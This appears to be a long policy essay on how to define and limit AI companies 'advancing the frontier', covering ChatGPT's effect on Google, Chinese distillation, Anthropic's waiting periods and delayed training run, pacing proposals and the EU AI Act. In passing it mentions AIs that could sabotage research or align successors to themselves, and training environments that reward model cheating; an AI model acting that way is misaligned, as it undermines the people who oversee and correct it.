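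We can only guess when Google would have launched its chatbot if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT. The best-informed guess comes from Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Goldman quotes him as saying in 2025 that "in a different world" Google would probably have launched its chatbot "maybe a few months down the line". If he meant three months after ChatGPT, OpenAI brought Google's launch forward by about three weeks, and if he meant eight, by almost six months. Pichai has a reason to make the interval sound short, since a long one would suggest that OpenAI had caught Google unprepared.

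Google already had a chatbot, LaMDA, which it had offered to a small number of people. ChatGPT therefore affected when Google released a chatbot much more than when it could build one. Pichai said that Google's version still had many problems at the time. In internal slides, Google made safety a priority for chatbot search but set a lower standard for other products, where it would try to reduce problems such as toxicity and misinformation rather than prevent them. If ChatGPT led Google to accept that lower standard, it caused the kind of shortcut that people fear in a race, but a definition based on dates would not capture this effect.

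The effect on later models may have been larger. Hao reports that Jeff Dean, then head of Google's research division, had urged his colleagues after GPT-3 to pool their computing power for one giant model. Google's leaders adopted the idea only after ChatGPT came out, and then merged the company's two main AI laboratories to build Gemini. Nobody knows when they would have done so without ChatGPT. A might be a few weeks if K is the level of a basic chatbot, but it could plausibly be a year or more if K is the level of a model like Gemini.

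Not all the activity was progress. The Decoder, citing Bloomberg, mentions dozens of initiatives to put generative AI into products, which one employee described as "throwing spaghetti at the wall". Pichai has disputed that fear drove the response. In The Hans India's *Sundar Pichai Admits Google Was Ready for ChatGPT but Moved Too Cautiously*, he recalls being "excited because I knew the window had shifted". His motive makes no difference to A, provided ChatGPT shifted the window.

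### How far Chinese developers depend on US models

As of 2026, the most careful estimates of this kind concern Chinese developers. ChinaTalk puts them 6 to 7 months behind the US frontier and estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work closely. It calls this "drafting", after cyclists who ride behind a leader to save energy. Drafting includes distilling models, stealing secrets, using techniques that US companies have already proven, and buying training data and practice environments a few months late, when they are much cheaper.

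The estimate combines work by two organisations.

- Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed the US frontier by about seven months on average, judging by public releases.
- IFP, a US think tank, estimates that the top US laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones. From the past relation between compute and capability, it calculates that this should produce a lead of about 13 months.
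- IFP then estimates that distillation recovers about 6.5 of those months, using scarce evidence such as DeepSeek's experiments with R1.

Subtracting 6.5 months from 13 leaves a gap close to the one Epoch observes, which is mildly reassuring. The middle step depends on how compute is converted into time. If a 16-fold compute advantage equals 13 months, a year of progress takes about 13 times as much compute. If a year took only nine times as much, the same advantage would equal 15 months.

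Recovering half of a sixteenfold compute lead is equivalent to a fourfold gain in compute, because 4 × 4 = 16. That fits Epoch AI's guess that distillation makes compute several times as effective, though Epoch calls the evidence patchy. The saving depends heavily on the test. In the R1 experiments, distillation cut the pretraining compute needed by a factor of several on GPQA Diamond and by a factor of a hundred or more on MATH.

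ChinaTalk would add about two months to estimates of the present gap, because US companies often use their best models internally for a while before releasing them. This doesn't fit easily with the other figures. If the true gap is nine months and compute alone predicts 13, drafting shortens the gap by only four months. If distillation still shortens it by 6.5 months, the gap without distillation would be over 15 months, which is more than the difference in compute explains. US companies may also have better methods, or one of the inputs may be wrong.

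Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* puts Chinese AI three to six months behind American AI. Saif Khan, a Washington researcher, thinks that gap could almost double without distillation. The article adds that much of China's progress is homegrown.

The scale of the copying is clearer than its effect on how fast competitors advance. In Senate testimony, Helen Toner (2026) cited Anthropic's finding that three Chinese companies had used over 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its models. By September, according to Hindustan Times, Anthropic had counted more than 180 million messages to five companies in five months. Anthropic then tightened its defences and says it has cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent.

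If that figure is right, the crackdown is a natural experiment, and the gap should now widen. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports estimates that it could reach nine months. But the US government tightened its rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies at about the same time, so either change could cause a wider gap.

Whether any of this counts as advancing the frontier depends on the meaning of "others". The Chinese developers trail several American companies, so distillation speeds them up without changing when the first rival reaches a new capability. The 6.5-month estimate also covers all US developers together. Anthropic's own share might be small, because distillers could have used OpenAI's or Google's models if Anthropic alone had stopped selling its own. Still, Anthropic asks policymakers to disrupt distillation to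 protect the US lead, which would be hard to reconcile with a claim that access to its models makes no difference to rivals.

### Whether Anthropic sped up the race

Critics of Anthropic begin with its founders' work at OpenAI. Amodei co-led the team that developed GPT-2 and GPT-3, and several other future founders worked on those models or on the research that justified scaling them. By Hao's account, Amodei wanted to train GPT-3 on all ten thousand chips of a new supercomputer, while some colleagues favoured a more gradual approach. An enlarged GPT-2 also helped persuade Bill Gates to accept Microsoft's first investment in OpenAI. One critic guesses that OpenAI's existence brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years, and holds Amodei's circle mostly responsible.

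Hao's evidence supports the claim about OpenAI better than the claim about Anthropic's founders. The leaders of Google and Meta were spurred by ChatGPT, not GPT-3, and OpenAI launched ChatGPT after the founders had left. The critics therefore have to show that OpenAI would not have scaled its models without the founders, but Hao describes Altman and Sutskever as keen to scale them too. The founders very probably made this happen sooner, but "a few years" is one person's guess about the effect of OpenAI as a whole.

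Anthropic's decision to hold back the first Claude is the main evidence on the other side. At a Council on Foreign Relations event, Amodei said the company delayed the release by roughly six months, partly because it wasn't sure it wanted "to kind of kick off a race". ChatGPT started one at the end of November 2022, so the delay could have postponed the race by a few months at most, and only if Claude would have caused as much excitement as ChatGPT did.

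Later products are harder to judge. A participant in *Does Claude-3 push capabilities?* suggested that even if Claude 3 had led OpenAI to release GPT-4.5 sooner, Anthropic might not regard this as pushing the frontier, because more refined language models did not meaningfully increase any specific risk. In the notation above, he proposed counting only dangerous levels of K. This restriction is reasonable, but a company could use it to excuse any single step toward a dangerous level.

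Amodei replies that a company at the frontier also changes how its rivals behave. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "race to the top", in which AI companies compete on safety. Its November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), explains one way this works. Amodei writes that many recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He also admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

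On this reply, rivals reach new capabilities earlier but behave better once they have them, which may be worth the trade. A could still be large even if this is right. Amodei's evidence for the better behaviour also has the same weakness as the critics' evidence for the speed-up. Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence then advocated similar steps for the whole industry, but nobody can observe what the accord would have contained without Anthropic's example.

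Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that a company can set this example from second or joint first place. Amodei concedes much of the point in a footnote to his essay, saying that the race to the top still works for a company that isn't leading, only less powerfully. That leaves whether leading adds enough influence to justify the extra acceleration, and neither writer tries to measure the influence or the acceleration. Mowshowitz thinks the acceleration isn't justified because he considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate. He also worries that job candidates may praise a practice mainly to fit in at Anthropic, which would give rivals a false impression of how much it matters to recruits.

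His alternative also has a drawback, because a company tied for first place would presumably put about as much pressure on its rivals as a company alone in first. Even a company that follows a matching rule can't assume that A is zero.

### What could count as evidence

Release dates are easy to observe, but they don't always show whether one company's launch made a rival develop models faster. A rival sometimes clearly changes its release date after a competitor's launch, but it may only be shipping a model it had already finished, as OpenAI probably did in December 2025. Two companies may also release models close together because both were working towards the same season or conference.

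Internal documents are better evidence of what caused a competitor to change its plans. Memos and recordings leave little doubt that ChatGPT changed Google's. However, managers may exaggerate an emergency to motivate their staff, or present an existing project as a response to it. Google's review council met less than two weeks after ChatGPT appeared, but some of the products it reviewed were already due in May. The most useful documents would be schedules for the same model from just before and just after a rival's launch. Even then, the old schedule might have slipped anyway, as software schedules often do.

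Changes in investment are public for many large companies, but they usually have several causes. A company that doubles its chip orders after a rival's launch may be reacting to the launch, to its own sales, or to good results from its latest experiments. Chip orders also take time to result in new models, so they show that a company intends to go faster well before anyone can tell whether it has succeeded.

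One could also ask forecasters, just before and just after a launch, when a rival will reach K. If their median answer moves from December to October, the launch may have brought the date forward by two months. But the forecasters may instead have learned from the launch that the problem was easier than they had thought, in which case the rival would have reached K in October anyway.

### How well the definition fits the worry about racing

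This definition suits concerns about racing better than any benchmark or compute limit, because it measures whether rivals speed up. It would have counted ChatGPT as an advance, for example. It suits other concerns poorly, because a company could secretly build a model far beyond everyone else's and use it to build a stronger one without changing any rival's schedule. The value of A would be zero, even though the company might have created the most dangerous system in the world.

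This definition also leaves more room for argument than the others. An inspector with full access to every developer could settle most disputes about the private frontier once there was an agreed test, but couldn't see what a rival would have done without the launch. Whichever side has the burden of proof will therefore often lose. Nearly every company would count as complying if critics had to show that its launch sped up the race, but almost no company could prove that its launch didn't.

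Some disputes are narrower, however. Hardly anyone denies that ChatGPT made other companies hurry, so people disagree about how many months sooner those companies advanced and which capability to count. An inspector could also clear a company in some cases. If a rival had already trained a model at level K before the company's launch, the launch can't have made that rival reach K sooner. But it may have made the rival release its model sooner, and an earlier launch by the same company may have made the rival hurry to reach K.

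## Fixed capability limits and waiting periods

Some rules set a level of capability, K, or a length of time, and bind any company whose model reaches it, regardless of how that company ranks against others. Several such proposals appeared in the second half of 2026 under the name "pacing the frontier", though not everyone meant the same thing by the phrase.

### What "pacing" means

In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a short statement that 1,386 of them have signed, including Amodei and Pachocki. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted the option to have more time if automated research sped up progress so much that no one could understand or control the results.

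The signatories did not define "pace" or name a capability level or a speed. Their personal comments differ. Jasjeet Sekhon of Google DeepMind wrote of pacing "the frontier of the riskiest capabilities", which would exempt harmless subjects. Leo Gao of OpenAI wanted everyone to coordinate to slow down the race.

A week later, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, took the phrase to mean "moderating the time at which AIs above a specified capability level are developed" in a given jurisdiction. Applying this definition means choosing a capability level, K, and asking when the first AI above it will exist. If that AI would have been developed in March 2028 and a law postpones it to March 2029, the delay is one year, regardless of which company develops it. The choice of K matters a great deal because a low K restricts companies now, while a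 high K might not affect them for years.

In his September essay, Amodei described pacing as building AI "at a balanced rate", with companies taking enough time to align and safeguard their models and outside evaluators confirming that they have done so. This description doesn't include K, but he hoped to gain "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability, which is the kind of goal Lifland and colleagues define. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control.

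### Four ways to pace US companies

Lifland and colleagues offer four options for US regulation, which they call tentative. They would start with the simplest to carry out and move towards harder ones, but would use only one of the two in the middle of the table.

| Option | Example | What counts as an advance |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | All computing power goes to running models for outside customers | Any improvement in frontier models, including internal ones |
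| Minimum shares of compute | 70 per cent for outside customers, 25 per cent for published safety work | Nothing directly; officials adjust the shares as measured capabilities change |
| Cap on models used for AI research | Only models that finished training at least nine months ago | Using a newer model for AI research |
| Risk limit | Less than 1 per cent existential risk a month | Anything that takes a company's risk above the limit |

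Compliance with the pause is easy to check, because a company that uses all its computing power to serve customers has none left for training. Lifland and colleagues see the pause as a stopgap until other rules are ready.

If both minimum shares are fractions of a company's total computing power, the company keeps 5 per cent for everything else, including secret research on capabilities. A company that had been using 60 per cent for such research would have to cut it to a twelfth. But if its total computing power triples every year, the computing power for this research returns to its old level in a little over two years, unless officials raise the minimum shares. The rule therefore slows progress but sets no fixed limit on model capabilities.

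The nine-month rule needs only a date, so nobody has to measure a model's capability or decide whether it leads. At the ECI's recent pace of 14 points a year, a nine-month-old model is about 10 points behind the current best, so the company's research would depend on noticeably weaker assistants. Lifland and colleagues add that the delay postpones the time when AIs could sabotage research or align the next model to themselves. The company could still train and sell a stronger model every month if its staff and older models could build one.

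Under the risk limit, a capable model with good protections might comply while a weaker, carelessly run one did not. Companies would have a reason to agree on safer algorithms even if these were ten times less efficient. Lifland and colleagues consider this the ideal approach if regulators can carry it out well, but they warn that subjective assessments make it more vulnerable to a malicious or incompetent government. The example limit of 1 per cent a month is also less strict than it sounds, since the risk adds up to about 11 per cent over a year. Because no such catastrophe has happened, two competent assessors could easily differ tenfold in their estimates of the same company's risk.

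### Anthropic's 14-day rule

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would try a short waiting period of its own. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) reproduces the commitment, which covers "each model that advances the frontier of capabilities". For the first 14 days after training such a model, Anthropic will not use it for research aimed at making future models more capable.

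That wording doesn't define the frontier or specify whose models count, how to measure them, how large an advance must be or who decides. News reports paraphrased it in different ways. The Straits Times wrote of "any new frontier models", which would include a model that only equals the best existing one. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) described models that raise the highest level of performance. Anthropic had used "our capability frontier" in the Sonnet 5 system card to mean the best of its own models.

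Suppose Anthropic's best existing model scores 170, the best released rival scores 174 and the best unreleased rival scores 178. The three possible readings give different results for a new Anthropic model.

| Frontier meant | New model scores 172 | New model scores 176 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own | Wait | Wait |
| Public | No wait | Wait |
| Private | No wait | No wait |

For the waiting period, "frontier" is best read as Anthropic's own frontier. The wait is meant to give people time to study a new model before it helps build the next one. Anthropic's researchers need that time whenever a model is more capable than those they already know, even if a rival has a better one, because the rival's model doesn't help them understand their own. This reading also means Anthropic doesn't have to guess what its rivals are keeping private.

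The starting date is open to interpretation too. If the 14 days begin when pretraining ends and post-training takes a month, the wait ends before the model is finished. If they begin after post-training, engineers might already have used intermediate versions for research, unless the rule covers those versions.

Safety work is exempt from the 14-day wait. According to Mynavi News, Anthropic will use a new model for security and safety research during that period once it has confirmed that the model is safe to use internally. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by a software engineer, reports that Amodei allows for an evaluator to judge what counts as safety work. It criticizes him for not mentioning anyone checking the 14 days or logging the jobs that used the model. For now, Anthropic apparently decides both when the rule applies and whether it has complied. It can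 also drop the rule, since Amodei presents the company's voluntary steps as experiments rather than permanent commitments (Parekh, 2026, in *AI*).

### How much time a wait buys

A waiting period doesn't stop research, because staff can carry on with older models. Suppose the company would otherwise have used its new model for research from the first day, and that building the next model takes longer than the wait. The wait then delays the next model by

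**delay = w × (1 − s₀/s₁)**

- w is the length of the wait.
- s₀ is the speed of research with the older models.
- s₁ is the speed of research with the new model.

If the new model makes a company's research 10 per cent faster, waiting 14 days to use it delays that research by 1.3 days. If the model doubles the speed, the delay is seven days. The table shows the formula's results for Anthropic's wait and for both ends of the range Amodei wants in law. The last column gives the largest number of successive generations possible in a year if each helped build the next and building took no time.

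| Wait | Delay if research is 10 per cent faster | Delay if research is twice as fast | Most generations in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 1.3 days | 7 days | 26 |
| 60 days | 5.5 days | 30 days | 6 |
| 90 days | 8.2 days | 45 days | 4 |

A waiting period therefore has little effect on ordinary progress and much more on a runaway process in which each model quickly builds a far better one. Amodei seems to have such a process in mind when he compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. According to The Straits Times, he thinks even a limited delay keeps a new model from starting on its successor immediately.

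But a waiting period limits only the number of steps in a year, not their size. It also falls far short of the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September. Even if every wait delayed the company by the full 14 days, gaining one year would take 26 generations of models.

### A waiting period in law

Amodei wants Congress to require a longer wait from every company at or near the frontier, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which a qualified agency could extend substantially. In the passage that Häggström quotes, Amodei explains that recursive self-improvement covers a broad range of activities. At one end, AI companies have for years used models to write code that filters training data. At the other, a model might build its successor with no human involvement, which Amodei thinks may soon be possible and would be dangerous for any company to attempt. He proposes the waiting period as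 a principled way to draw a line between the two. Nobody would need to decide how much help from AI is too much, because the new model couldn't help with capability research at all until the wait was over.

The proposed law would apply to a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities", so its effect depends on which models it uses for comparison. Suppose a leading company finishes a model that scores 160 on 1 January and has to wait 90 days, until April, before using it for research. In early March, a rival whose previous best model scored 150 finishes one that scores 159. If the law compares models across the industry, the rival's model is not more capable than the best existing one, so the rival can use it at once, a month before the leader can use its own. If the law compares each model with the same company's earlier ones, both companies have to wait. A fixed threshold below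 both scores would also make both wait.

Amodei's last principle uses fixed thresholds. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he prefers them to caps on computing power. Regulators would block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability levels without matching improvements in safety. An agency such as CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, would set the levels, and Amodei proposes no values. Adequate safeguards could lift this limit, K, as with the one Anthropic announced for itself in 2023, but the company would no longer choose K or judge its own safeguards.

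The record of compute as a measure partly supports his preference. A cap on training compute is easier to check, but GPT-5 took the lead on the ECI with probably less training compute than GPT-4.5, so a cap set just above GPT-4.5 would have missed the advance. A compute cap also treats well-protected models the same as poorly protected ones. The weakness of capability thresholds is that regulators who wanted to block training in advance would have to rely on forecasts or on tests during the run. Parekh mentions that Amodei credits OpenAI for using perplexity, which a company can check during training, as a measure of capability.

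If the agency set the hacking threshold at the level OpenAI calls Critical, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra would both be above it, as would any competitor's model that caught up with them.

OpenAI proposed a different kind of limit on the same day as Amodei's essay. According to Tech Trenches, Altman wrote that "we need limits on how smart superintelligence can get relative to people". Such a rule would compare AI with people, whose abilities change far more slowly than those of rival models. OpenAI did not give a number or say who would enforce the limit.

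### The delayed training run

Anthropic also postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted this. The company wanted to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, and it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security and related work and is moving more than 100 others, including some of its senior technical leaders.

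Smaller-scale research and development continued inside the company, according to Mynavi News, so the delay may have set progress back by less than six weeks. In Anthropic's illustrative normal year, compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple. At that rate, six weeks of algorithmic progress would make the January run about 13 per cent more efficient than a November run on the same chips, and the resulting model somewhat better. Moving so many people away from capability work could easily reduce this gain, and might slow Anthropic more than the delay does.

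Amodei called a six-week delay very substantial in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic was leading, the delay could use up much of its lead. At the recent pace, a delay of that length holds the public frontier back by about 1.6 points on the ECI, or less if a rival releases an equally good model in the meantime.

Outsiders have trouble confirming even that the delay took place. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date. The company's share prospectus, filed on 26 October, did disclose that it had postponed pretraining a new frontier model for more than a month to guard against theft of the model's weights. The delay is probably real, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. But Anthropic had already chosen the delay and told investors about it at least five weeks before Amodei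 presented it as a step towards pacing the frontier.

Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. The 14-day rule applies to one internal use, and the postponement applies to the start of pretraining. Unlike a matching rule, all three limit Anthropic regardless of what its rivals do.

### Objections from people who want to stop

Häggström, a mathematician, thinks the 14-day rule is hopelessly inadequate. He assumes, generously in his view, that six more generations of Claude remain before Anthropic can no longer stop its AI from taking control of the world. Six 14-day waits would then give everyone 84 more days of life. That is the most the waits could gain, because he also assumes that no progress happens during them. If each new model doubled the speed of research, the formula above would give a gain of 42 days.

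He wants Anthropic to stop altogether, and thinks that anyone on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay it, without waiting for competitors to do the same. This position is called "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". The writer Scott Alexander has argued against it, and Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, have criticised Alexander's argument. Wider discontent seems to be growing. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) describes mounting criticism from the AI safety community, which Anthropic once counted as its closest ally.

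In his second essay, Amodei calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. In September, according to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, he judged a broad international slowdown or pause unlikely in the near future because it would be hard to verify and some party might cheat. He considered a limit on the speed of self-improvement one step less difficult.

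The two men disagree mainly about how dangerous the present course is. Someone who expects it to end in extinction will not be reassured by a wait of two weeks or 90 days, because the same model is then used to build its successor. But if the leading companies are only a few months apart, one company stopping alone also delays the frontier by a few months at most, unless its example persuades others. The case for stopping alone therefore depends heavily on raising awareness, and nobody knows how governments or competitors would react.

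### Fear of regulators and of a Chinese lead

Other critics object to giving officials the power to stop a model. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account on a partisan website, quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company. He argues that Amodei devotes pages to aligning AI but none to aligning the regulators who would control it. He also expects large companies with many lawyers to write the rules and shut out newcomers.

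Amodei's law would spare small companies, but a new company would face the full testing and waiting requirements just as it became a serious competitor. A fixed 90-day wait gives officials little to abuse beyond the power to grant or refuse extensions, while the power to decide that a model's safeguards don't match its capabilities leaves far more room for favouritism or political pressure. Lifland and colleagues make a similar point about their own risk limit.

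Anthropic had earlier circulated a draft bill that gave officials much less power. According to Tech Trenches, only the Commerce Department could have asked a judge to stop a model, and it would have had to point to an imminent danger of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of damage above $1 billion. Advancing the frontier, by any amount, would not by itself have been grounds to halt a model.

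The objection about China is that a US law binds only US companies. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump dismissed the September essay by saying "whoever wins AI wins". China's reaction was also hostile, and the state-run Global Times called the proposal an attempt to curb Chinese development. Amodei estimates the US lead at six to 12 months and would combine his rules with tighter controls on chips and on China's remote access to data centres.

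If each new model doubles the speed of research, a 90-day wait sets US companies back about 45 days per generation. Four generations would then use up a six-month lead if Chinese developers kept their present pace. But Lifland and colleagues argue that slowing US development would slow China too, because Chinese companies learn so much from American models and would have weaker ones to distil and less advanced methods to steal. That would preserve part of the lead, but probably not all, since some of China's progress is its own.

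### Separating safety work from capability work

The exemption for safety work may be the weakest part of the waiting period. During the 14 days, Anthropic's staff may use a new model to improve alignment, and Mathur reports that the company's current alignment work includes strengthening its reinforcement learning environments and its pretraining data. Fixing an environment so that it no longer rewards cheating should make the model trained in it more honest, but it may also make that model better at programming, because it has to learn to solve problems it could previously pass by cheating. If Anthropic counts this as safety work, the new model can help train a more capable successor from the first day of the waiting period.

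Tech Trenches objects that the company draws the line itself, and quotes Amodei's remark that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". Amodei was arguing for a law, but the legal waiting period would have the same exemption. An evaluator inside the company could judge the borderline cases if someone recorded what the model had worked on. The evaluator could easily spot a training run that Anthropic had passed off as safety research. A better training environment would be harder to classify because it would serve both safety and capabilities research.

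Lifland and colleagues avoid the distinction in their rule on shares of compute. Auditors would check that the company had published all the code and results from the 25 per cent share, with limited exceptions, rather than judge whether the work was really about safety. The theory is that no company wants to give its best capability research to competitors. Publication removes much of the incentive to cheat, but any capability gains from the safety work would reach every rival at once. A company under the 14-day rule could keep such gains to itself, which is better for limiting the race but gives it more reason to stretch the definition of safety.

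## Writing one condition from several measures

Each measure misses advances that another would catch. A compute limit would have missed GPT-5, for example, and a general index can miss a model that is exceptional only at hacking. A condition can combine several measures, but it must then specify how many a model has to exceed before the company is in breach.

### Any one, most or all

The table applies three combinations to five invented models. "Yes" under a measure means the model exceeds its best rival by more than the permitted margin: three points on a composite index, five percentage points on a hacking test, or a factor of two in training compute. The "Real advance" column assumes that experts with full access have settled the question.

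| Model | Index | Hacking | Compute | Real advance | Any one | Two of three | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Breach | Breach | Breach |
| B | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Breach | Breach | Missed |
| C | No | Yes | No | Yes | Breach | Missed | Missed |
| D | No | No | Yes | No | False alarm | No breach | No breach |
| E | Yes | No | No | No | False alarm | No breach | No breach |

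If any one measure is enough, the rule wrongly forbids D, the product of a wasteful training run, and E, which its developer tuned for benchmarks. If all three are necessary, the rule wrongly permits B, which is strong because of an efficient new method, and C, a hacking specialist. Requiring two of the three leads to only one mistake, permitting C, but that may be the most dangerous mistake in the table.

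Suppose that each measure detects 80 per cent of real advances and wrongly flags 5 per cent of other models, and that these errors are independent.

| Rule | Real advances caught | Other models wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 99.2% | 14.3% |
| Two of three | 89.6% | 0.7% |
| All three | 51.2% | 0.01% |

The two-of-three rule looks like the best compromise, but assuming that the measures err independently makes it look more reliable than it is. If hacking questions have leaked into a model's training data, its hacking score and its index score may both be too high, which is enough to cause a false alarm.

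How the measures are combined also affects how easily a company can evade the rule. If the rule applies only when a company exceeds all three thresholds, the company can avoid it by staying under one, and compute is the easiest to control. It could train with 1.9 times its best rival's compute and lead by any distance on the other two measures. If exceeding any one threshold is enough, the company has to stay under all three.

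Anthropic's proposed federal framework combines thresholds with both "and" and "or", covering only developers that exceed the compute threshold and at least one of the two financial thresholds. A start-up with $100 million in revenue and $700 million in research spending would not be covered, even if its model were as dangerous as a covered company's. Anthropic suggests adding a capability threshold later, because developers may eventually need less compute to train dangerous models.

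### A presumption that the company can rebut

The European Union's AI Act uses a measurement of training compute to assign the burden of proof. Under *Article 51*, a general-purpose model has "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Commission presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP.

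The European Commission's *Article 52* lets a developer contest this presumption. The European Commission (2025) explains in its guidelines how the procedure works.

1. The developer estimates the model's training compute before the large pretraining run begins. If the total will exceed the threshold, it must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing this.
2. It may attach arguments that the model will not match the most advanced ones, with benchmark results or forecasts of them as evidence.
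3. The Commission accepts the arguments only if they "manifestly" call the presumption into question. Before rejecting them, it sends the developer a draft decision and hears its reply.
4. The developer has to meet the extra duties while it waits. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when the developer learns of the decision.

The developer bears the burden of proof throughout. It can't avoid the status by citing its safeguards, because the Commission treats safeguards as a way of managing the risk, not as evidence that the risk is absent.

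Designation lets the Commission cover models that the compute threshold misses. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists, using the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. The European Commission's *Recital 111* mentions several, including the training data, the number of business and end users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. The Commission weighs the criteria in an overall assessment, without a formula. A developer can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only if it has new reasons.

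A rule against advancing the frontier could work the same way. If a company planned to use 1.5 times the compute of its best rival's model, an evaluator would presume that the new model advanced the frontier until the company showed otherwise. Missing evidence would count against the company, so it would gain nothing by making its model hard to test. GPT-5 would not have triggered the presumption, but the evaluator could still have designated it as advancing the frontier based on its scores. The criterion about users could even have covered ChatGPT.

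However, a mistaken presumption would do more harm under a frontier rule. In Europe it leads to extra testing and paperwork, but under a frontier rule it would delay a harmless model. Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's decision, and a frontier rule would need one.

Rebuttals may also become common. The Commission does not consider "most advanced" a fixed level of capability, but the compute threshold stays at 10^25 until the Commission changes it. If the number of models above the threshold grows as Kumar and Manning forecast, many developers could eventually argue, correctly, that their models are far less capable than the most advanced ones.

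### Use of the procedure by December 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. The Commission also asked developers of models with systemic risk about their extra duties. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that it later asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents.

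These requests concern how companies meet their duties, not whether their models should have the status. By early December, no successful rebuttal or designation of a model under Annex XIII appears to have been made public. This is only weak evidence that no company has tried to rebut the presumption, because a developer has little reason to publicise its arguments.

The procedure also depends on honest reporting. Uuk describes an open letter to EU leaders warning that the most demanding obligations depend on what companies declare about themselves. The signatories want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute and test results. A company that understates its compute can avoid the presumption about its model, but if the Commission finds out, it can still designate the model and fine the company.

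### A sample condition

The following text illustrates how a company could settle the open choices in a commitment of about 100 words. No company or government has proposed it.

> Before the company begins pretraining a model, an independent evaluator will name a composite index and a hacking test. If the model beats every other company's generally available models by more than three points on the index or five percentage points on the test, the company will not offer it to outside users, even selected ones, or use it to improve other models. The company's models may not together raise the index's public record by more than five points in any twelve months. The evaluator will measure each model without safeguards, use the index edition then in force, and decide whether the company has complied.

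The limit for each model uses the "any one" combination, so a model that specializes in hacking can't pass just because its index score is modest. Previews count when the company offers them but not when its rivals do, so the company can't classify them to suit itself. "A model" could follow the European Commission's definition, which treats all the developer's later training of a model as part of the same model. The company then couldn't claim that another round of post-training had produced a new model for which it could choose tests again.

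The twelve-month limit can be written as

**Σ max { 0, c(mᵢ) − F(tᵢ) } ≤ 5**

- c(mᵢ) is the index score of the company's i-th release in the past twelve months.
- F(tᵢ) is the highest score of any generally available model just before that release, including the company's own models.
- Σ means the sum over all the company's releases in that period.

Suppose the record is 150. The company releases a model that scores 152, a rival releases one that scores 154, and the company then releases one that scores 157. The record has risen by seven points, but the company added only five of them, two with its first model and three with its second, so it has just reached its limit. A rule that measured every release from a fixed baseline would also count the rival's two points against the company.

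A limit of five points for each company may still do little to slow the industry. If three companies each used their full limit, they would raise the record by 15 points a year, slightly more than the recent pace of 14. Halving the recent pace would require a limit of about 2.3 points for each of the three.

Naming the tests before training stops the company from choosing whichever ones suit the finished model. But a test may saturate before the model is ready, so the evaluator could name a harder replacement in advance and keep the questions secret.

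### Verdicts on four models

The next table applies the separate definitions and the draft to four models. Except in the draft, all margins are zero and "lead" means a lead over other companies' models. The table omits a rule about publication because it would apply to papers, not models. The table treats a verdict as settled when the evidence makes it very probable.

| Definition | Claude 3 Opus | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | Missing fact |
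|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECI lead over released models, previews covered | Breach | Undetermined | Breach | No breach | ECI score for Mythos Preview |
| Lead in any category | Breach | Breach | Breach | Breach | None |
| Matching rule on the ECI, general release only | Breach | No breach | Breach | No breach | None |
| ECI lead over all trained models | Undetermined | Undetermined | Undetermined | No breach | Scores of rivals' unreleased models; ECI score for Mythos Preview |
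| Record training compute or pretraining loss | Undetermined | Undetermined | Undetermined | Undetermined | Comparable figures from each developer |
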